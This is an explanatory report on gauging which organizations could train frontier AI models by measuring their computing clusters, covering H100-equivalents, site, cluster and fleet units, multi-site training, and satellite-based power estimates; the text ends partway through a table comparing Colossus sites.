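# Counting who can train frontier AI by who controls the largest computing clusters

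## What a training cluster is and why its size is used to judge who can reach the frontier

A training cluster is a group of AI chips connected fast enough to all work on one AI model at the same time. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and their competitors train their models on such clusters, the largest of which hold hundreds of thousands of chips. Few organizations have clusters that large, so analysts use cluster size to estimate how many organizations could train a frontier model, meaning one whose general capability is at or close to the best available at a given date.

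A count of released models includes only organizations that have already trained a frontier model and made it public. A company that has just filled a building with chips is left out until it releases one. A capacity-based count, which uses the computing capacity each organization controls, includes that company from the start. It also includes companies that have the chips but will never train a leading model on them, which causes much of the method's difficulty.

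### Chips, training runs and the H100-equivalent

An AI chip is a processor built for the arithmetic inside AI models, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. The main examples are Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. They do thousands of multiplications at once and save time by storing each number in 16 or 8 bits, whereas scientific computing often needs 64.

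A large model consists of billions of adjustable numbers. In a training run, chips pass batches of data through the model, measure its errors and adjust the numbers slightly, repeating the process for weeks or months. The work is counted in FLOP, each of which is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A run's total is called its training compute. Chip speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s).

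Training a frontier model takes far more computation than any single machine can do in a practical amount of time. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* estimates that Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI) used about 500 trillion trillion operations to train its Grok 4 model, which would take a 2024 iPad Pro some 400,000 years. One Nvidia H100, a data center chip, performs at most 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second and would need about 8,000 years. At that peak speed, 100,000 H100s, roughly the capacity xAI used, would finish in a month. Real training runs are well below peak speed, and at 40% of it, a common assumption, the work would take about ten weeks.

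Each adjustment to the model builds on the one before, so the chips in a cluster have to exchange results after every step before any of them can start the next. Developers also split a model that exceeds one chip's memory across several chips, which then pass intermediate results back and forth within a step. A slow link anywhere leaves expensive hardware idle. Manufacturers therefore pack chips tightly. One standard Nvidia rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 of them and draws more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data center. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) notes that poor networking lowers the speed a system achieves and prolongs training, although an owner can usually fix it for 10 to 20% of the system's total cost.

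Because clusters contain different chips, analysts convert chip counts to a common unit, the H100-equivalent (H100e). They multiply the number of chips by the peak 8-bit speed of each and divide by the peak 8-bit speed of one H100. The unit was in public use by early 2024, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, used it with investors. Air Street Press reported that he told them the company would have about 350,000 H100s by the end of the year, and around 600,000 "H100 equivalents" including its other GPUs.

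Summit, a US government supercomputer that led the world in AI performance in 2019, had 27,648 Nvidia chips of an older type. Their combined 16-bit speed equals that of about 3,500 H100s, so counting the chips without converting them to H100 equivalents (H100e) would overstate Summit's size about eightfold. Pilz and colleagues caution that the H100e is not a standardized measurement and gives only a general sense of scale. Peak speed also doesn't account for software. AMD's MI300X chip has a higher theoretical speed than the H100, but the analysis firm SemiAnalysis judged it less useful for large training runs.

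### From training compute to a pool of contenders

Cluster size is used as a measure because AI models have become more capable as developers have used more compute to train them. According to Pilz and colleagues, the training compute of notable models has grown by a factor of four to five each year since 2010, and they treat this growth as a major driver of gains in language models and image generation. Because algorithms and data improved over the same years, the link supports only a rough expectation that a developer far behind in compute will usually struggle to match the leaders.

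Compute in turn needs chips, as the arithmetic of a run makes plain:

training compute = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilization × duration

Utilization is the share of the chips' theoretical peak speed that the run achieves. A developer short of chips can train for longer, and the largest runs have become about 1.4 times longer each year. This trend cannot continue for long, because runs would last 16 months by 2030, longer than an earlier analysis found optimal. Most of the growth in training compute has come from more powerful clusters. The performance of the leading company clusters has grown about 3.0 times a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 gives 4.2, which matches the yearly growth researchers have measured in the training compute of the largest models.

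Assembling chips at this scale takes years and billions of dollars. Colossus, the xAI cluster in Memphis that was the largest in March 2025, had 200,000 chips, an estimated hardware cost of $7 billion and a power requirement of about 300 megawatts, as much as 250,000 US households. Costs have risen since. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) puts the typical price of a gigawatt of server power at $44 billion, including $30 billion for computing hardware. It also reports that large sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt of total power. Money looks like a harder barrier than time, because a sufficiently rich and determined newcomer can shorten the wait. xAI reportedly built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days, against an initial estimate of two years.

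If all this holds, the organizations with very large clusters are the ones that could reach the frontier, and an outsider can list them without knowing anything about their research. Clusters are also easier to observe than the other things a developer needs. Skilled staff, training data and unpublished methods leave few traces, whereas a gigawatt of chips needs rows of cooling equipment that are visible in satellite images.

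The weak step in this method is assuming that whoever holds the chips is using them to train frontier models. Air Street Press, in *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), warns that "A GPU order is not a cluster" and that contracted capacity is not a training run. At the start of July 2026, it tracked about 100,000 deployed chips of Nvidia's Grace-Blackwell generation and 1.66 million that buyers had only announced. Even a finished cluster may be serving customers instead of training models, or its owner may lack the people to train a leading model. The owner may also rent it out, as SpaceXAI has done with Colossus, which Anthropic has leased since May 2026 according to the *Compute Index*. Renting also lets a developer with no large cluster of its own reach the frontier. Outsiders can see that a site is running, but they often cannot tell which of these is happening, and Epoch AI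 concedes that they often do not know for sure who is using the chips.

### Earlier attempts to count

Public rankings of large computers began in scientific computing. Since 1993, the Top500 list has ranked supercomputers by how fast they solve a large system of linear equations in 64-bit arithmetic, a benchmark called LINPACK. The list became the standard reference for national computing power, but it is a poor guide to computing power for AI.

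The TOP500 list is incomplete partly because owners choose whether to enter their machines. Running the benchmark takes engineers and machine time away from paying work, and cloud companies don't want rivals to know about their largest systems. Chinese owners stopped submitting machines in 2022, presumably to avoid US sanctions, although a Chinese system named LineShine took first place in June 2026, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). The June 2025 edition gave no figures for the supercomputers that xAI and OpenAI used, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD supercomputers take gold and silver in latest Top500*.

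The Top500's benchmark, LINPACK, is also a poor measure of AI computing power. Microsoft's Eagle and Japan's Fugaku score about the same on it, but Eagle is nearly seven times faster in the 8-bit arithmetic that AI developers now use. Someone using the list to count contenders would have ranked the two machines side by side. The list is also adding fewer new systems. *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (Shilov, 2026) reports that the November 2026 edition had the fewest in 33 years, while new hardware went to AI data centers.

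A count aimed at AI appeared in late 2022. That October, the State of AI Report team and the search company Zeta Alpha first published figures on which chips AI researchers named in their papers. By December their Compute Index also ranked AI-centered supercomputers, according to Zeta Alpha's *State of AI Report* post. The index now counts Nvidia chips by owner or operator, with separate columns for deployed, installing and announced systems, and does not count rented chips again under the tenant. At the start of July 2026 it listed 460,904 deployed chips of the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, and 200,000 of those were in Colossus. Air Street Press describes the index's figures for national machines as exact where published and those for large private fleets as best-available estimates. The restriction to Nvidia is a more serious limit for counting frontier contenders, because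 Google runs mostly its own TPUs and the index therefore badly understates its computing power.

The idea of a threshold reached a wider public in August 2023, when Patel and Nishball (2023) described access to compute as "a bimodal distribution" in *Google Gemini Eats The World*, an article for SemiAnalysis. They wrote that a handful of "GPU-rich" firms had more than 20,000 of Nvidia's A100 or H100 chips, while everyone else was "GPU-poor". They expected OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, X and Meta to have the most computing power per researcher. They counted well-known AI firms such as Hugging Face, Databricks and Together among the GPU-poor, along with European startups and a government-backed supercomputer. Business Insider reported the split within a day. The article is a polemic, and its cutoff describes who had what in 2023 without establishing that a frontier run required 20,000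 chips. Later counts use the same basic method more carefully, picking a number of chips and listing the companies above it.

### The 2025 dataset of AI supercomputers

Pilz and colleagues compiled a dataset of AI supercomputers. They defined one as a system on a single contiguous campus that uses chips suited to AI training and had at least 1% of the leading system's performance when it began operating, so the threshold rose as leading systems improved. They ran web searches covering January 2019 to March 2025 in 12-day windows and used a language model to extract names and chip counts from more than 20,000 websites. They then checked the candidates by hand and added systems from existing lists, including the Top500. The dataset contains 501 systems from 2019 to 2025, plus 225 older ones for comparison.

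"Trends in AI Supercomputers" estimated growth from the 57 machines that ranked in the world's top ten when they started up. Performance grew 2.5-fold a year, doubling every nine months, and the increase came about equally from more chips and from faster ones. Hardware cost and power needs each roughly doubled every year. Colossus in March 2025 had more than 50 times the performance of Summit in 2019. Growth has since exceeded this trend. The paper projected about 500,000 H100e for the leading system of June 2026, but Epoch AI estimated that Meta's Prometheus site had 760,000 by the end of May.

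The ownership figures are the most relevant to who can reach the frontier. Pilz and colleagues classed a system as private if a company owned it, public if a government body or university did, and mixed if it was jointly owned or was a private project with more than a quarter of its funding from a government. Companies' share of total performance rose from less than 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60% to about 15%. The performance of the leading company systems grew 2.7 times a year, compared with 1.9 times for the leading public ones. As a result, El Capitan, the largest known public machine, had 22% of the performance of Colossus. El Capitan cost about $600 million and Colossus $7 billion.

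This shift is probably real. The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, but governments publish far more about their machines than companies do, so it should understate the companies' share. A search for contenders in 2025 could therefore leave out government laboratories and universities as cluster owners and miss few contenders, though some of them rent from the companies.

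The dataset is too incomplete to show how many companies could train a frontier model. Its coverage ranges from 43% of Meta's chips to none of Apple's, and it includes fewer than 4% of Google's TPUs. The paper therefore reports shares by sector and by country (about 75% for the United States and 15% for China) and does not compare individual companies. It also finds that from 2019 to 2025 the largest company system consistently had about ten times the performance required for the largest known training run, not counting the experiments that precede such a run. A company with a tenth of the leader's capacity could in principle have trained the largest model of its day, so more companies may have been able to reach the frontier than a ranking of the largest clusters suggests.

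Epoch AI has since narrowed the gaps in coverage by measuring data centers' cooling equipment in satellite images and checking the results against permits and company statements. In November 2025 it tracked 13 American sites with about 15% of the AI computing capacity delivered worldwide. By September 2026 its *AI data centers* explorer covered 86 sites and an estimated 44% of capacity. The largest site in late 2026, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, holds about 1.5 million H100e by Epoch AI's estimate, though a site of that size does not necessarily work as a single training cluster.

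Getting from estimates of this kind to a number of organizations takes five steps:

1. Choose the unit to count: a site, a connected cluster or a company's whole fleet of chips.
2. Estimate how much computing power each unit holds.
3. Decide who controls it, since the owner, financier, operator and tenant can all be different organizations.
4. Set the bar, meaning the capacity that a frontier training run needs.
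5. Add up the organizations that clear the bar.

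## Choosing the unit: a site, a connected cluster or a company's whole fleet

The choice of unit can move a company from the middle of a ranking to the top. In Epoch AI's data for June 1, 2026, five companies each owned a site larger than any of Google's, but Google's sites together had more computing power than any other owner's.

Analysts work with three units. A site is one building, or several close together, whose AI chips share an owner or operator. A training cluster can be part of a site, a whole site or several sites connected by fast enough links. A fleet is all the AI chips a company owns or can use, wherever they are.

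### Sites

Epoch AI publishes the most detailed public estimates of large AI data centers, and it counts them by site. It defines an AI data center as one or more buildings that are near each other, share a hardware owner or facility operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. It sets no hard limit on distance but uses less than 10 km as a rule of thumb. A single building and a large campus each count as one data center, and the buildings on a campus need not be networked together.

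Ownership matters as much as distance when choosing the unit. In New Albany, Ohio, Google's campus is across the street from Meta's (*Data Centers 2026*, 2026). Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that researchers studying Meta's Prometheus site in the same business park also came across Amazon and Microsoft sites. A count by location alone would merge these four competitors into one site.

The main advantage of counting by site is that outsiders can observe a site from above and look up its permits for generators or construction, which are tied to an address and sometimes name the owner. They have no comparable evidence for a network, because its cables run inside buildings or underground.

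Where a site ends is partly a matter of judgment. In late October 2026, Elon Musk announced two more facilities for SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, called Gun Range and Spam. *Two more SpaceXAI data centers planned for Southaven* (Harress, 2026) describes the enlarged Colossus 2 as spanning several locations along the Mississippi-Tennessee border. An analyst could reasonably count the additions as new sites or as growth of the existing one.

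A site can also hold several clusters. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* traces the construction in stages, using the filing SpaceX made before its stock market listing. A first cluster of about 110,000 Nvidia GB200 processors was running by October 2025, and a second, with 110,000 of the newer GB300s, by April 2026. At least 220,000 more GB300s had followed by June. Epoch AI put the total in August at 1.1 million H100e and listed three users: SpaceXAI, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor. It is hard to tell from that total how many of the chips any one of them could use for a single run.

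Epoch AI warns that the largest data center is not necessarily the largest training cluster. An owner might not use a data center as one cluster, even if all its servers share a network, and a cluster could span several campuses. Treating a list of sites as a list of clusters can therefore overstate or understate a company's position.

### Connected clusters

The connected cluster is the most natural unit for judging who could carry out a large training run, because chips that cannot exchange results quickly enough add little to the run. The speed of that exchange depends on the network's bandwidth, which is the amount of data a link carries per second, and its latency, which is the time a message takes to arrive. A developer can raise bandwidth by laying more cable, but the speed of light limits how far latency can be reduced.

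Microsoft's Fairwater data centers, built for training, are designed for both high bandwidth and low delay between chips. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) describes racks of up to 72 Nvidia chips, with 1.8 terabytes per second of bandwidth between chips in the same rack. Chips in different racks exchange data at 800 gigabits per second, or 0.1 terabytes per second. The buildings have two stories so that engineers can stack racks above one another and shorten the cables. Data Center Frontier's *Microsoft’s Fairwater Atlanta and the Rise of the Distributed AI Supercomputer* reports that joint operations between chips run millions of times per training step, so even tens of meters of extra fiber cause a measurable delay.

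*Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (2026) describes how Google builds its clusters from basic blocks of 64 TPUs. Each block fits into one rack, and each chip is wired directly to its neighbors in a three-dimensional grid. A pod, the largest group with these direct links, contains 8,960 chips in the TPU v5p generation. Data travels between pods over Google's ordinary data center network. A large cluster therefore consists of much smaller groups, and chips communicate fastest within their own group.

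Buildings on the same campus can differ for the same reason. Links between buildings need longer-range equipment, which costs more. SemiAnalysis describes the usual result as "islands" of computing, with high bandwidth within each and lower bandwidth between them. An owner may also save money by giving some buildings a simpler network from the start. Musk has described some buildings at Colossus 2 as wired for training and one as wired more simply for inference, or running a finished model to answer users' requests.

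Inference puts far less load on the network than training does and, as Tom's Hardware notes, does not require the same tight synchronization. A copy of a model may need only a few chips, and it answers its own users without exchanging data with the other copies. Thousands of copies can therefore run in a building whose network would be far too slow to train one large model. From above, that building would look much like one built for training, and each chip would add the same H100e to the site's total.

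A company determined to train in an inference building could probably rewire it, since better networking usually costs little compared with the whole system. The wiring therefore matters a great deal when counting who could start a training run tomorrow, but it may matter less than the number of chips when counting who could reach the frontier within a year or two.

Clusters are hard to count in practice because data is lacking. Microsoft states that each Fairwater data center runs as a single cluster, but few owners are so explicit, and outsiders can't check such claims. Epoch AI also cautions that builders sometimes give a group of GPUs too little networking for the most demanding AI work, so a large number of chips in one building is weak evidence of a training cluster.

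### The legal definition in the 2023 US executive order

The US government chose the connected cluster as its unit when it first tried to make companies report their computing power. President Biden's executive order on AI of October 30, 2023 directed the Commerce Department to require reports from anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster, including its location and total computing power. Until the department set its own technical conditions, a cluster fell under the order if it met three tests:

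- Its machines stood together in a single data center.
- Networking of more than 100 gigabits per second connected them, directly or through other machines.
- Its theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10²⁰ (100 billion billion) whole-number or decimal operations per second.

Dividing by the peak 8-bit speed of one H100 converts the speed test into H100-equivalents:

10²⁰ ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 50,500 H100e

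An H100 is half as fast with 16-bit numbers as with 8-bit numbers, so a cluster would need about 101,000 of them at 16 bits. The order did not specify a precision, and the choice greatly affects how many sites qualify. Epoch AI estimates that Google had 13 AI sites operating on June 1, 2026. Twelve had enough chips to pass the speed test at 8 bits, but only six would pass at 16 bits if Google's chips slow down in the same proportion as Nvidia's.

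The threshold for computing speed was high when the order appeared. In August 2024, the largest site in Epoch AI's data had only about 80,000 H100e. Two years later, Colossus 2 had 22 times the required computing speed, if all of it counts as one cluster. The networking requirement was never demanding for new AI hardware. Fairwater's links between racks, for example, are eight times as fast as the order required.

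In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a rule to require the reports every quarter. It kept the 10²⁰ figure and raised the networking threshold to 300 gigabits per second. The bureau had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025.

For counting purposes, the weakest part of the order's definition is its restriction to a single data center. A company with two linked data centers, each slightly below the speed threshold, would have had no reportable cluster, even if it trained one model on both.

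### Training across several sites

Whether two distant sites can act as one cluster depends on how the developer divides the work between them. The main ways of dividing it differ in what the sites have to send each other and how often.

| How the work is divided | What the chips exchange | How often | Where it works well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of the model on different chips | Intermediate results of the calculation | Many times per step | Inside a rack or pod |
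| Copies of the model on different data, in step | Proposed changes to the model's numbers | Once per step | Between pods, and between sites with very fast links |
| Copies that train separately for many steps | Accumulated changes | Once in many steps | Between distant sites with ordinary links |
| Reinforcement learning with attempts made elsewhere | New versions of the model one way, attempts and scores the other | After each update, or less often | Between distant sites |

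Distance slows training more when sites must exchange data often. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, so a message between sites 1,000 km apart takes at least 5 milliseconds. One such delay is trivial in a training step that lasts several seconds, but a thousand exchanges in a row would add at least 5 seconds and might double the length of the step. Developers therefore keep the parts of a model close together and put complete copies at different sites.

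Google has trained its models across data centers for years. *Gemini* (2023) reports that the company trained the largest model of its first Gemini generation on TPUs in several data centers. It divided the model within each pod and the data between pods. Google's network was fast enough to keep all the copies of the model in step, which the company calls synchronous training.

Google repeated the method on a larger scale for a later generation. *Gemini 2.5* (2025) reports that the company trained that model on several 8,960-chip pods in multiple data centers. Hardware failures interrupted the run several times an hour, but Google's software continued with fewer chips, so each interruption delayed training by tens of seconds instead of ten minutes or more. The run's goodput, a measure of how much time went into effective training progress, was 93%. Google's 2026 paper on its supercomputers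 reports 97% on a similar measure for the first Gemini generation, which was trained at a smaller scale. Training was therefore efficient even when divided between data centers, although these figures do not isolate the effect of distance.

Gemini 2.5 was one of the leading models of 2025, so its training seems to contradict Epoch AI, which says that clusters of several networked campuses are uncommon and that developers have demonstrated them only below frontier scale. Part of the explanation may be that Google can use "data center" for each of several neighboring buildings, which Epoch AI would treat as one site. Google has not published the distances between its data centers, so its statements show that a frontier run can extend beyond one building, but not whether it can extend across several states.

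OpenAI has said less. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites the company as saying it trained GPT-4.5 in more than one data center, and adds that the distances between them are again unknown. The paper predicts that the practice will spread as developers run short of power at single locations. It cites analysis suggesting that hyperscalers, the largest data center companies, could link distant sites using the large amount of unused optical fiber already buried across the United States.

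Microsoft, which supplies computing power to OpenAI, plans to train models across distant sites. Its announcement *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes a dedicated fiber network meant to let its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta work on one training job. Microsoft has deployed 120,000 miles of fiber for the network. The company chose separate states because this made land and power easier to find. Mark Russinovich, its chief technology officer for cloud computing, says developers now need "not just one datacenter, not two, but multiples of that". This is good evidence that Microsoft expects to train across sites, but weaker evidence that it has done so at full scale, because the announcement names no finished model.

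A company that owns several sites and links them by fiber may still be unable to use them as a single cluster. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX ran into delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centers. *ScaleAcross* (2026) observes that software for large-scale training is typically designed for the fast, short links within one data center.

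Developers with slower links can have each site train its own copy of the model for many steps. The copies diverge until the sites combine their changes. Sending one 16-bit number for each parameter of a trillion-parameter model takes almost an hour over a 5-gigabit-per-second link. That is too slow to do after every step, but it can be practical once every few hundred steps.

*Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) presents a version of this method developed at Google. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) summarizes a test in which a model with 12 billion parameters was trained across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. The method needed 236 times less bandwidth than synchronous training, and the model matched the quality of one trained in a single data center on standard benchmarks. Sites with different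 generations of chips could take part, each at its own pace, and if one site failed, only its latest contribution was lost.

This is still unproven for the largest models. Microsoft describes the largest training jobs as involving trillions of parameters, around a hundred times as many as in the test, and a small loss of quality or efficiency could be expensive at that size. If it worked equally well for those models, the connected cluster would lose most of its usefulness as a unit for counting, because any company with enough chips could train on all of them.

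### Why reinforcement learning tolerates distance

Everything so far concerns pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks such as math or programming problems, a grading system scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to make successful approaches more likely.

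Generating the attempts is inference. Many copies of the model work at once, and none needs information from the others until it finishes its attempt. The attempts are mostly text, which takes up little space compared with the model. The heavy traffic comes after an update, when the training chips have to send the new version of the model to the chips that generate attempts. A delay of a few seconds matters little, because a copy can spend minutes on a long task.

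*TensorHub* (2026) reports measurements for such a setup, with the training chips in one data center and the attempts in another. In the standard arrangement, every receiving GPU was idle for 7.8 seconds because all of them were downloading the new model version over the same slow connection. The researchers then sent it between the data centers only once and let the other GPUs copy it locally. Two GPUs waited 2.5 seconds for the first delivery, and the rest waited about 0.45 seconds. In pre-training, by contrast, such a pause after every step would leave the whole cluster idle for much of the run.

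The part of reinforcement learning that adjusts the model still needs closely connected chips. But a building wired for inference, such as the one Musk describes at Colossus 2, can help train a frontier model by generating the attempts it learns from. As developers devote a larger share of their computation to reinforcement learning, a single well-connected cluster becomes a worse guide to what they can train.

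### Fleets

This is the main argument for counting a company's whole fleet. A fleet count also includes computing used for work that doesn't need one big cluster, such as running smaller experiments and generating artificial training data, and it treats a company that built ten medium-sized sites the same as one that built a single giant site.

Google is the clearest example of how the choice of unit changes the ranking. Its 13 operating sites in Epoch AI's data held about 1.6 million H100e on June 1, 2026, but the largest, in Pryor, Oklahoma, held only about 310,000. Meta's Prometheus, then the largest site of any company, had 760,000. A ranking by largest site places Google behind Meta, Amazon, SpaceXAI, Oracle and Microsoft, even though Google's sites together had about twice the capacity of Prometheus. The real gap is probably wider, since Epoch AI's list covered only about a quarter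 of the world's AI computing capacity that spring.

SemiAnalysis deals with this by treating linked campuses as one unit. *Data Centers 2026* reports that SemiAnalysis's ranking of the largest AI data centers in early 2026 had two groups of Google campuses at the top, one around Omaha, Nebraska, and the other around Columbus, Ohio. Amazon's New Carlisle site came fourth, although Epoch AI expected it to be the first to reach a gigawatt. The choice of unit does not fully explain the disagreement, because Google's Columbus and New Albany sites total 430,000 H100e in Epoch AI's figures for June, still far less than Prometheus. SemiAnalysis also includes ordinary cloud computing in its groups, and estimated that only about half of the gigawatt around Columbus was for AI.

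Counting fleets has its own bias, because it favors companies with large businesses other than training models. Much of a hyperscaler's fleet handles users' requests or serves cloud customers, and the company cannot move those chips to a training run without losing revenue or breaking contracts. A fleet may also include old chips and small, scattered sites that would add little to pre-training. A company with 500,000 chips in one cluster could be better placed to train a large model than one with 1 million spread over 20 cities.

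Even so, the fleet is the better basis for judging who could train a frontier model, with the largest site as a check. Counting fleets may exaggerate how much of its hardware a company can use for one run, but an analyst can allow for that when setting the threshold. It is a more serious error to exclude a real contender, which can happen when only the largest site is counted. A threshold of 500,000 H100e at a single site would have excluded both Google and Microsoft on June 1, 2026, though each had more than a million in total and Google had been training leading models across several data centers since 2023. Analysts still measure individual sites, because those are what outsiders can see, and then add them up for each company.

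## Estimating how much computing power a site holds

An AI data center turns nearly all of its electricity into heat, and most of the equipment that removes the heat stands outdoors. Analysts count that equipment in satellite images to estimate how much power a site can use. They then work out how many chips the site could run on that power and convert the number of chips into computing power, measured in H100e.

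Epoch AI's version of this method is the best documented. SemiAnalysis also works from satellite images, but it sells its model to companies and does not publish it, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. The federation adds that even Epoch AI doesn't explain in detail how to read the images, so outsiders would find that step hard to repeat.

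### Finding a site and dating its construction

Epoch AI learns of new sites from company announcements, news reports, social media and other databases. For example, its researchers first learned of Amazon data centers in Mississippi from The New York Times. They knew only that some were in Madison County, so they searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. The buildings there matched an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana.

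From above, a data center can look like a warehouse or a factory, but it has a distinctive combination of cooling units with large fans, rows of backup diesel generators along the walls, and an electrical substation nearby.

Large sites open in stages over months or years, so the researchers compare images from different dates. Free, low-resolution Sentinel-2 satellite images can show when builders cleared the land and finished the roofs. Counting fans requires commercial images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. Drone and thermal images sometimes help show whether a building is running.

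Air quality permits provide some of the missing information. A data center normally needs one because diesel generators and gas turbines pollute the air, and the application often states the number and size of the generators. Companies often install enough backup power to run the whole site at its peak, so the generators' total capacity is a useful clue to peak demand. At the largest AI sites, however, backup power is increasingly well below peak demand. Permits also describe plans, which can change.

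Cooling equipment is the most useful clue to a site's computing power, but many Amazon data centers have no obvious cooling equipment to count. One is the campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, which cools its chips with outside air. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead uses roofs and generators to date the campus's buildings. The researchers treated the first seven buildings as operational in June 2025 because all their roofs had been complete for more than five months. That October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, a number consistent with those seven buildings. The researchers took the power figure for 14 buildings planned for 2028 from an air permit that Amazon filed in May 2026.

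### From cooling equipment to power

The aim of this step is to find the site's IT power, meaning the electricity its computing equipment can draw, without cooling and other overhead. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space of a unit predict fairly well how much heat it can remove. The calculation is then:

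IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The division is necessary because the cooling system also removes heat from power supplies and lighting, which do no computing.

For a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, the model's estimate closely matches a figure derived from a permit. The building has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and their combined capacity is 210.5 MW according to the model. The permit lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute, which is equivalent to about 212 MW using standard industry conversions.

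The model is sometimes less accurate, because the same unit can remove between half and twice the predicted heat, depending on how its owner runs it. When Epoch AI had another figure for comparison, the model's results were between 77% and 118% of it. Those comparisons somewhat overstate the model's accuracy, because the researchers tuned it on some of the same data.

Misidentifying the type of cooling can be a worse error than miscounting fans. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers first mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW. They caught the error because that was far too much for a building of that size. A mistake that produced a plausible number would be harder to notice.

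The researchers therefore compare several kinds of evidence where possible. For Oracle's site for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, they had six estimates of total power per building, some based on direct reports of its capacity and others on cooling equipment or chips. These ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and they settled on 147 MW.

### From power to H100-equivalents

A gigawatt can mean quite different amounts of computing, depending on what the power figure covers. Epoch AI distinguishes between the power of the chips, the servers that hold them, all the IT equipment and the whole facility. The table applies its figures to the GB200, a common Nvidia system. "Chip" here means one of the system's GPUs.

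| What the figure includes | Power per GB200 chip | Computing power in 1,000 MW |
|---|---|---|
| The chip alone | about 1,200 W | 2.1 million H100e |
| Plus its share of the server (other processors, memory, networking) | 1,833 W | 1.4 million H100e |
| Plus other IT equipment, such as switches between servers | 2,090 W | 1.2 million H100e |
| Plus cooling, lighting and electrical losses | 2,500 to 2,900 W | 0.9 to 1.0 million H100e |

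The last row depends on peak power usage effectiveness (peak PUE), the ratio of a site's total power to its IT power at peak. When Epoch AI has no better evidence, it uses a ratio of 1.4 for most companies and a lower one, 1.2, for Google, Amazon and the other hyperscalers.

The researchers next identify the chips. Some owners disclose the type and number, which gives the most reliable estimates. Otherwise, the researchers look at which chips the company was buying and assume that it installed them about three months after the sale. They therefore infer that a Google building that opened in early 2026 holds a mix of two TPU generations, v6e and v7, and that a Microsoft building that opened by the second quarter of 2025 holds Nvidia's B200, the GPU inside the GB200.

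Misreading product specifications can make an estimate wrong by a factor of two. Nvidia usually advertises a speed that assumes "sparsity", a way of skipping some calculations, and this is double the speed that applies to most work. The name GB200 is also ambiguous. It properly refers to a module with two GPUs, but when people in the industry mention 50,000 GB200 chips, they usually mean 50,000 GPUs.

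With the doubled speed removed, one GB200 chip counts as 2.53 H100e, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). A site with 1,000 MW of IT power would then hold:

1,000,000,000 W ÷ 2,090 W per chip ≈ 478,000 chips

478,000 chips × 2.53 ≈ 1.2 million H100e

SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 had 1,246 MW of IT power in late 2026. At the same rate, it would hold about 1.51 million H100e. Epoch AI lists 1.475 million, about 2% less. A small shortfall makes sense because many of the site's chips are newer GB300s, which draw more power for the same 8-bit speed.

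This comparison checks the arithmetic but is weak evidence that the estimate is right, because both numbers use the same specifications. Agreement between separate kinds of evidence is a better test. In its stock market filing, SpaceX gave chip numbers and power for each stage of Colossus 2, and Epoch AI calculated from them that the site had 946 MW of IT power in June 2026. The cooling equipment in satellite images could support about 850 MW, and the gas turbines about 900 MW. These three figures are within about 11% of one another, so a large error at this site is unlikely. Few owners disclose as much as SpaceX, so most estimates have less support.

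### Why ranking by power differs from ranking by computing power

New Carlisle had 1,037 MW of IT power in late 2026, about five-sixths as much as Colossus 2. But it had only 818,000 H100e of computing power, little more than half as much as Colossus 2, because its Trainium2 chips provide less computing power per watt. Epoch AI estimates that a Trainium2 chip counts as 0.66 H100e and draws about 871 W, including its share of the power used by other IT equipment. A gigawatt of these chips provides about 750,000 H100e, compared with 1.2 million for GB200s.

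New Carlisle's ratio is slightly better than that because its two newest buildings add 132,000 H100e for only 127 MW. Epoch AI uses almost exactly the same ratio for the Trainium3 chips in the planned buildings, which suggests that Epoch AI assumes newer chips in these two buildings too.

The choice of measure can change which site ranks first. At the start of November 2026, before the latest expansion of Colossus 2, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* ranked New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW and Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. Colossus 2 had over a third more computing power than New Carlisle.

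Older and less efficient chips further widen the range of computing power per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* lists a mix of Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 chips at Colossus 1, which gets about as much computing power from each megawatt as New Carlisle. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Chinese site in Inner Mongolia where each megawatt yields about 40% as much as at Colossus 2.

| Site | IT power | Computing power | H100e per MW | Chips |
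|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 H100e | 1,180 | Nvidia B200 and B300 |
| Colossus 1 | 340 MW | 276,000 H100e | 810 | Nvidia H100, H200 and B200 |
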